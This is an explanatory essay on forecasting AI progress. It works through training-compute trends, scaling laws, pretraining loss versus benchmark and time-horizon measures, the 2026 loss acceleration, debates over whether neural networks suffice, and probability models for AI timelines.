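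The trend had already ended. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, used at most about twice as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run by then would have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Carey was right that the growth could not last, and had said that it might stop before reaching the ceiling. But a run twice the size of AlphaGo Zero's cost far less than $20 billion, so the growth can't have stopped when it did because money ran out at the ceiling.

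Epoch AI's later work suggests that the 2018 trend was too steep from the start. Its researchers found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They treated AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master as outliers, and a trend line through the record-setting systems fitted much better without them. The 2018 trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, which was unusual because it ran 1,600 simulations for every move of millions of practice games, while a language model learns from text people have already written.

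In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing four to five times a year, or doubling every five to six months. The longer-term rate was similar. From AlexNet to the release of GPT-4, training compute grew about 32-million-fold in ten and a half years, which is one doubling every five months. Anyone who estimated the growth rate from the AlphaGo Zero data point was soon badly wrong.

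Carey also compared training runs with the human brain, to judge when they might produce an AI as capable as an adult. Simulating a brain for 18 years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days by the median estimate Carey used, or roughly 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The estimates ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded, to 7 × 10¹³, which training runs would not approach for decades. Forecasting from computing power required a better link between operations and performance, which language models provided.

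### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p_i

If a model gave the correct tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its loss L is 0.92. Perplexity is e^L, so L is also called log-perplexity. Here the perplexity is about 2.5, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the loss on unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

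In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve. When a developer divides the training compute C well between model size and data, their formula is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

The constant C₀ depends on the text and how the model splits it into tokens. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The loss falls slowly but regularly, so a company can fit the curve to cheap models and use it to predict the loss of an expensive one before paying to train it.

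Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the formula in 2022. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training tokens, they estimated

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Training takes about 6ND operations. The forward pass takes 2ND of these, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, as with AlexNet.

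DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens. For Gopher the formula gives

1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Most of the avoidable loss came from too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with only 70 billion weights but 1.4 trillion tokens:

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94 (before rounding the terms)

Training Gopher and Chinchilla took similar amounts of computing power, 5.0 × 10²³ and 5.9 × 10²³ operations respectively by the formula 6ND. Chinchilla did better on most tasks, and on a broad set of exam questions it scored 67.5% against Gopher's 60%.

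The 2020 work had recommended spending most extra compute on a larger model. Ten times the compute called for a model about 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. In both formulas loss falls smoothly, but developers who followed the first one for two years got less out of their computers than they could have.

### Better methods and better data

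A scaling law assumes a fixed training method, but methods keep improving. OpenAI estimated that AlphaZero, a year after AlphaGo Zero, needed 8 times less compute to reach the same level. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that better methods take somewhere between about 2 and 22 months to halve the compute needed for a given performance. It still attributes more of the progress to growth in computing power than to better methods.

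The quality of the training text seems to matter more than the design of the model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, which means efficiency doubled every 13 months. The runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of what the largest models use, so the ratio between the two gains could be quite different for those models.

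By 2026 these gains were large enough to make computing power a less reliable yardstick. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models the company released that year were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, some of those models advanced the frontier of AI, and McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent improvement.

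A limit of 10²⁶ operations is about 620 times AlphaGo Zero's total. Reaching it in nine years takes just over nine doublings, about one a year. This figure is for one company, and others may have trained larger models, but it shows that a forecaster who knew only the number of operations would have underrated some of the best models of 2026. Pretraining loss should be a better predictor, because it falls when methods and data improve as well as when computing power grows.

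### Why loss does not predict abilities

A scaling law can predict a model's loss before training begins, but nobody has a formula that turns a loss into a list of what the model can do. One reason is that many tasks require a long series of correct steps. Suppose an answer has 20 steps and a model gets each one right with the same probability:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
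|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A steady improvement on single steps can look like a sudden new ability when a test counts only complete answers.

Loss also averages over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the decisive step of a mathematical argument. If a model raises its probability for these tokens from 1% to 90%, the average loss falls by only ln(90)/1000 ≈ 0.0045. A change that small is easy to miss, although the model has gone from almost always failing at the decisive step to usually getting it right.

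OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless regards loss as the best single guide to progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which he published at OpenAI in November 2026, gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss, or log-perplexity, of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

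If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−0.99) = 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the model with an error of 0.76 gave it 47%. The difference between a chatbot and a research mathematician looks small on this scale. These prediction errors are far below Chinchilla's 1.94 because code is easier to predict than general text and the models split text differently, so errors from different datasets can't go on one graph.

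Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he does not know which ones. No one knew in advance that mathematical ability would appear near 0.76 either. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, questions whether lower loss caused the jump in mathematical ability, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time.

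### Kaplan's objections

The strongest evidence against relying on loss came from Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In his December reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects that much of a model's later ability comes from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which pretraining loss does not measure.

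Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The models o1 and o3, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored far above GPT-4o despite having almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

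Pachocki acknowledges this gap and lists reasoning as an advance that loss does not measure. He and Kaplan disagree mainly about how to use loss. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits to loss that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan points out that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Companies could also put more effort into reinforcement learning without crossing the limit. Loss would then become a worse guide for forecasters too, because companies would have a reason to improve their models in ways it does not measure.

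### Time horizons

METR, an organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures ability more directly. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time that corresponds to a 50% success rate on the curve.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the results up to February 2026:

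| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to o1, the time horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. An update based on models from 2024 and 2025 shortened this to about 3.5 months, according to the post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. In its November 2026 report, METR estimated about 3.6 months.

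Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person, would have to double 7.4 times to reach a working year, about 2,000 hours. That would happen in the middle of 2030 if the length doubles every seven months, and in the spring of 2028 if it doubles every 3.5 months.

The measurements are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its limit, so METR's estimate for the model ranges from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 is 4.8 months using the low figure and 2.1 months using the high one. METR has since added harder tasks, on which the best public models reached up to 27 hours by November.

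The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a horizon of one working year could replace an employee for a year, though it does not refute METR's results for the tasks it tested.

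Progress on these tests sped up well before OpenAI's loss did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in those years, so a forecaster who followed only loss would have missed the acceleration.

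### The break in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

If computing power grows at a steady rate, a scaling law would normally lead a forecaster to expect the loss to fall by less each year, because each year removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss that remains. A sevenfold acceleration means that something besides steady growth happened at OpenAI.

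In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the online commenter gw suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of research, and several larger training runs quickly followed. gw presents this as the default explanation rather than as established fact.

The size of the change fits that explanation. If the exponent in Kaplan's 2020 formula applied to OpenAI's data, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would take

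(0.90 / 0.76)²⁰ ≈ 30

times as much compute, or the equivalent in better methods. Two years of ordinary growth, with a doubling every six months, supplies a factor of 16 from computing power alone, and better methods and data could easily supply the rest. This calculation is rough, because it ignores the loss that no model can remove. Allowing for that would raise the factor.

OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computers, and to a lesser extent to automation. But it also reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If so, the new slope could last or become steeper after OpenAI finishes catching up.

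Part of the bend might come from the measurement. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new method cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the loss per token rises by 11% even if the model predicts the code just as well. That would hide real progress in 2023 and 2024 and make the later acceleration look larger. It would not explain the fall in 2026 if the newer models all split text in the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact. OpenAI's test sample is also small.

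For forecasts, the choice of slope now matters more than any other assumption. A model at 0.76 needs a further drop of 0.06 to 0.08 to reach the range where Pachocki expects new abilities:

| Slope | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year (2022 to early 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.156 a year (since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |

In January 2026, the old slope implied that the loss would take more than six years to fall from 0.90 to 0.76, but OpenAI achieved this within a year. The new slope can't last indefinitely either, because at that rate the loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in less than five years, and a loss of zero would mean predicting every token of the code with certainty. The new slope is also based on nine months of models from one company.

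Losses from other companies would help to separate the explanations. If OpenAI was only catching up, companies that never fell behind in pretraining should show no comparable bend in 2026. If AI-assisted research is responsible, the bend should appear at several companies at about the same time. Microsoft has published one comparable figure, a loss of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 on OpenAI's test sample, but one figure isn't enough to show a bend. Kaplan's curve for Anthropic covers several years, and its changes of slope can be compared with OpenAI's, although its values can't be compared directly.

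## The 2019 forecast that deep learning would fade: how to allow for a change of method

Forecasts based on computing power and loss assume that neural networks will remain the main method in AI. In January 2019 there was good reason to doubt that assumption. In an article, Hao used word counts from research abstracts to document the rise of neural networks after AlexNet, yet concluded that the era of deep learning might soon end.

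### What the 2019 study found

Hao found three shifts in the abstracts of 16,625 AI papers from the open archive arXiv. The largest came before neural networks took over. By the early 2000s, researchers had moved away from programs built on hand-written knowledge. Of the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among those that declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" were among those that gained most. Hao attributes this shift to useful programs needing too many rules. The other two shifts were the growth of neural networks in the early 2010s and of reinforcement learning a few years later.

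The archive's AI section begins in 1993, so the forecast needed a longer history than the data covered. Hao summarised that history as one leading method per decade:

| Period | Leading method |
|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks |
| 1970s | Symbolic approaches |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks, which link causes and effects by probabilities |
| 2000s | Support vector machines |
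| 2010s | Neural networks |

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that the 2020s should be no different, but he did not say what would come next.

Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a rough probability. If something has happened k times in n chances, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen at the next chance. The leading method changed at all five steps in Hao's list, so the rule gives a probability of 6/7, or 86%, for another change in the 2020s.

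That figure depends heavily on what counts as a change. Knowledge-based systems were a form of symbolic AI, and if the move to them isn't counted, there were four changes out of five and the probability is 5/7, or 71%. Hao's data also fit the list poorly, because they show several methods competing through the 1990s and 2000s with no clear winner until 2012. Only two changes spread across the whole field in about 60 years: from hand-written rules to learning from data, and then to deep networks. At one change every 30 years, the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − e^(−10/30), or 28%. A forecaster in 2019 could have defended anything from about 30% to 85%, and Domingos's forecast was near the top of that range.

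AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from a long-running Stanford study of AI, also suggested that the dominance of deep learning might be ending, and expected researchers to combine general learning methods with hand-coded ones. Most machine-learning researchers thought there was plenty of time for such changes. In a late 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), 289 of them gave a combined 50% chance that machines would outperform typical workers at almost all paid tasks by 2060.

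The same survey contained a hint that deep learning could still make further progress. In 2016 researchers had given even odds that an AI would write a bestselling novel by 2059. By 2019 the date had moved to 2034, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the transformer's success with language may be the reason.

### Why neural networks kept their place

Earlier methods lost their lead when extra effort brought little improvement. Rule-based systems became harder to extend with each rule added, and support vector machines gained little from ImageNet's million photographs. Neural networks kept improving with more data and computing power. Counting words in abstracts could show how popular each method was, but not whether it could still improve.

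Much of the change Domingos expected happened within deep learning. Transformers replaced most of the convolutional and recurrent networks of 2018, and training on unlabelled text became the usual first step. This shift would not show up in Hao's categories, because an abstract about a transformer still belongs under neural networks. A forecast that new designs would displace the leading networks of 2018 would have been right.

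Money and equipment also favoured deep learning. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because the available machines happen to suit it. Graphics cards built for video games suited neural networks. Once the networks succeeded, companies designed chips, software and datasets around them, so a rival method would have to overcome a lead in both equipment and results. In the 1970s and 1980s a few government agencies could end a wave of research by withdrawing grants, but by 2019 deep learning was earning money in search and advertising.

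Three years of the decade remain, but in December 2026 every leading general-purpose model is a neural network.

### How far research has narrowed

A method can also stay dominant because too few people develop the alternatives. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of this in 1.84 million arXiv papers from before September 2020. They identified the AI papers by their vocabulary, then used a program to group words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, which gave 557 usable topics.

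They measured diversity in several ways. Suppose p_i is topic i's share of all research and d_ij is the distance between topics i and j, which is larger when the two seldom appear in the same papers. Two of the measures are

concentration: Σ p_i²  
Rao–Stirling diversity: Σ p_i · p_j · d_ij

With four topics of equal size, concentration is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one topic grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, concentration rises to 0.52. Rao–Stirling diversity also accounts for how different the topics are. Four equal topics at a distance of 1 from each other score 0.75, while four variations on one idea, at a distance of 0.2, score 0.15. A third measure, from the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up distances regardless of how many papers each topic has.

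On the two measures above, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose and levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another way of choosing papers, another way of finding topics and an equal number of papers from each year. The pattern mostly held, though diversity declined at the end in some versions.

This is weaker evidence of narrowing than the paper's title suggests. The measures also track subjects rather than methods. If one group uses a neural network to read medical scans and another uses a similar network to recommend films, the two papers add to measured diversity. The rise after 2012 may partly reflect deep learning's spread into new subjects. That would make the field more dependent on one method even as its diversity score rose.

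In random samples of 1,000 papers, those with company authors covered a narrower range than university papers on every measure. Companies specialised in deep reinforcement learning, recommendation systems and getting more out of graphics cards, while universities did relatively more on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning. Papers with company authors received 26.5 citations on average, against 13.6 for the rest. After Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic, year and the number of institutions, papers with company authors still received about twice as many citations.

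Comparisons between individual organisations are less clear. Companies were generally narrower than other organisations on the measures based on concentration and Rao–Stirling diversity, but only three of those twelve estimates are clearly distinguishable from zero. Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies, which may have influenced their choice of subjects, but the study can't establish that it did.

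### What dependence on one method does to a forecast

A limitation of one method used to slow AI progress in only a few fields. In 2010, a limitation of support vector machines would not have affected Go programs, which used tree search, or speech recognition, which used hidden Markov models. In 2026, a limitation common to all large neural networks, such as an inability to keep learning while in use, would slow AI progress in programming, translation and scientific research at once.

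Advances in deep learning can also spread from one field to another. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2019) classes deep learning as a general purpose technology, like the steam engine or the microprocessor, because it keeps improving and many industries can use it. Researchers first used the transformer for translation, and within a few years they were applying it to photographs and proteins. Effects on the economy can take much longer, because people have to reorganise their work. American factories gained little from electricity until they changed their layouts to suit small electric motors, decades after its introduction.

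If neural networks ran into a common obstacle, researchers would need something else to try. In 2012 they had an alternative because a few groups had kept working on neural networks through 15 unfashionable years. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which each researcher gains most by improving the leading technology, even though everyone would benefit if someone kept developing a second one. Koch and Peterson's count of papers suggests that work on other AI methods had not disappeared by 2018. But those methods have had far less computing power and engineering effort than companies have put into neural networks, so it is hard to judge how well they could perform.

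All the forecasts in the previous section therefore assume that nothing essential is missing from neural networks, and their curves can't test that assumption.

### The dispute over whether neural networks suffice

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of whom worked mainly at universities, for a report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board. The report's panel of researchers pointed to weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events and causal reasoning. TechSpot quotes a remark to New Scientist in which one contributor,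 Stuart Russell, objected that companies had invested vast sums in scaling without a comparable effort to understand their systems.

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* presents the survey as evidence that researchers doubt neural networks alone can reach AGI. The question about scaling doesn't support that reading, because a researcher who expected a new kind of neural network to reach AGI would also have answered "unlikely".

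Another question, in which AAAI asked what percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, comes closer. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half. But only slightly more than 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and most of those worked on reasoning themselves. The 61.8% is probably about 160 people. It's also unclear what they were estimating, because there is no obvious way to say what percentage of a system like AlphaProof, which pairs a network with a proof checker, is symbolic.

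Three of the best-known critics of language models disagree about what should replace them:

| Critic | What language models lack | Remedy | Still relies on neural networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | An understanding of the physical world | Networks that learn to predict the consequences of actions | Yes |
| Richard Sutton | Goals, and learning from their own experience | Reinforcement learning that never stops | Probably |
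| Gary Marcus | Reliable reasoning beyond familiar examples | Neural networks combined with symbolic AI | In part |

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on his alternative. He has compared what children see with what language models read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 2 million bytes a second the eyes have sent the brain

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

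A child learns how objects behave from this data, which is about as much as the text used to train a large language model. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposes networks that predict an abstract internal representation of what will happen, much as MuZero does with its hidden states.

LeCun also argues that language models can't produce long answers reliably, because they write one token at a time and errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000.

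Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, supervised the doctorate of AlphaGo's David Silver. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. He said it has no goal in the world against which it could be proved wrong, and that it does not learn from its work after training ends. The system he prefers would be more like AlphaGo Zero than a chatbot.

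Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that neural networks need a lot of data and fail on cases unlike their training examples, so other techniques must supplement them. He published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August.

### What the Navier–Stokes proofs show

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For decades mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with much help from AI, proved that it can also happen without an outside force (Terence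 Tao, "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...", November 2026).

These proofs are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't reason reliably at length. LeCun's formula assumes that no error can be repaired. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already learned to recheck its own work, and a proof checker helps much more. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checking, the chance of a correct proof is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. If a program checks each step and the model retries the failures, it needs about 1,000/0.9 ≈ 1,100 attempts at steps in total. Real proofs are harder, because a valid step may not help complete the proof.

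A proof checker applies fixed rules of logic that people wrote, as symbolic AI did, and is not a neural network. The same is true of the calculators and programming languages that models use as tools. A computer checked OpenAI's proof, so Marcus can fairly claim that the finished system was a hybrid. But the checker could only accept or reject a proof, and people had had the same rules for years without finding this proof.

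DeepMind settled a similar question about AlphaGo by removing one part at a time. Nobody has published such a test for the Navier–Stokes agents, but results from the International Mathematical Olympiad are a rough substitute. AlphaProof relied on formal checking to reach the silver standard, while Gemini Deep Think reached gold with proofs in ordinary language and no formal checker. Neural networks could therefore do the reasoning at Olympiad level without symbolic help, though research proofs are far longer, which leaves more chances to miss an error.

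The mathematical results are much weaker evidence about the other objections. They don't test LeCun's point about the physical world, because proving a theorem doesn't require knowing how a cup falls. Sutton's claim that language models are a poor starting point looks wrong for mathematics, though reinforcement learning produced much of the recent improvement in reasoning, which supports his emphasis on reward. It is still unclear whether a model can keep learning through years in the same job.

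### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts that the present approach will probably produce a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). A company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without such an AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

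Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which agrees with taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

In their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. But METR is very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3, which the same calculation converts to 1.2 and 2.4.

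Lifland and colleagues checked the forecast with several extrapolations. Extending the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. A chart of how much research Anthropic has automated points to late 2027, and staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. This agreement supports the forecast less than agreement between independent methods would, because the methods draw on overlapping evidence, much of it from one company, and all assume that recent trends will continue. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

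The group's dates have moved a lot:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario "AI 2027" | Late 2027 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence, in the group's model | 2034 |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

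The first two dates come from The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, which also quotes Marcus dismissing "AI 2027" as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". The April 2026 date is Daniel Kokotajlo's median in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which he leads. The August date is also his. The rows describe different milestones, so they don't form a single trend.

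The group checks its own record. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Large revisions can be reasonable after new evidence, but a single estimate moved the forecast by a year or more in three months, so correcting that estimate could move it back.

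### A forecast with two branches

A forecaster can make the assumption about neural networks explicit by giving it a probability. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a milestone, such as an AI that can run a year-long software project alone, has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 if neural networks suffice. If they don't, the chance is 10%, because someone might find the missing method in time. With q for the probability that neural networks suffice, the total is

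P = 0.70·q + 0.10·(1 − q)

| Probability that neural networks suffice | If they suffice | If they don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 × 70% = 28% | 0.60 × 10% = 6% | 34% |
| 80% | 0.80 × 70% = 56% | 0.20 × 10% = 2% | 58% |

Two people can agree about every trend in computing power and still make forecasts that differ by 24 percentage points. Anyone who only extends the trend is assuming q = 100% and will answer 70%.

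Even enthusiasts have some doubt. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, says that nobody associated with the AI 2027 scenario put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 95%.

The formula also shows how one result should change other forecasts. Take someone who starts at 80%, and suppose the milestone has not arrived by 2030. The probability that neural networks suffice falls to

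(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 57%

Because the first milestone did not arrive, the forecast for another milestone in a different field, with the same odds and a similar period ahead, drops from 58% to 44%. If the first milestone had arrived, the forecast would have risen to 68%.

Shared dependence matters most for extreme outcomes. Take ten milestones, each with a 58% chance. If they were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.42¹⁰, or about 1 in 6,000. If all ten depend on the same question about neural networks and are otherwise independent, it is

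0.80 × 0.30¹⁰ + 0.20 × 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 7%

The chance of reaching all ten also rises, from 0.4% to 2.3%. A government that planned for ten separate technologies would badly underestimate the risk of being wrong about all of them.

### Whether AI could find a new method

The 10% in this example depends on how quickly researchers could find a replacement, and AI may speed them up. A commenter on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, explains that in the argument behind "AI 2027", companies first build AI that can do all the programming in AI research. Human researchers without further help might then need about five years to automate the rest of the research, but AI programmers would shorten that time.

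AI already does well when a result is easy to score. In "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures", Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten measurable faults in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The Navier–Stokes result also came from a problem with a clear test for success, but its originality is disputed. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

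Choosing what to work on seems harder for AI. In "TASTE", Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI-safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other people. Sarah Wang (November 2026) reported in "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE..." that two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. The test had only 92 pairs of proposals from one field, but it measures something close to the research taste that Lifland and colleagues extrapolate.

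Faster thinking also can't remove every delay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people would need ten years to find and develop a new method: four for ideas and programming, four for experiments that have to share limited computers, and two for building the first large system. If AI did the ideas and programming ten times as fast, the total would fall to 6.4 years, and even if it did them instantly, the other work would still take six years.

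Small experiments might also lead researchers to reject the right method. Deep networks looked no better than other methods on the small datasets of the 2000s, and their advantage became clear only when they were trained on ImageNet using graphics cards. An automated laboratory that ran thousands of small tests in 2005 could well have recommended support vector machines.

If research by AI systems raised the chance of finding a new method in time from 10% to 30%, the total would rise from 34% to 46% for the person who doubts neural networks and from 58% to 62% for the person who trusts them. The doubter should be cautious about claiming the extra 12 points, because the AI researchers would be neural networks too, and whatever they lack might be what the search requires.
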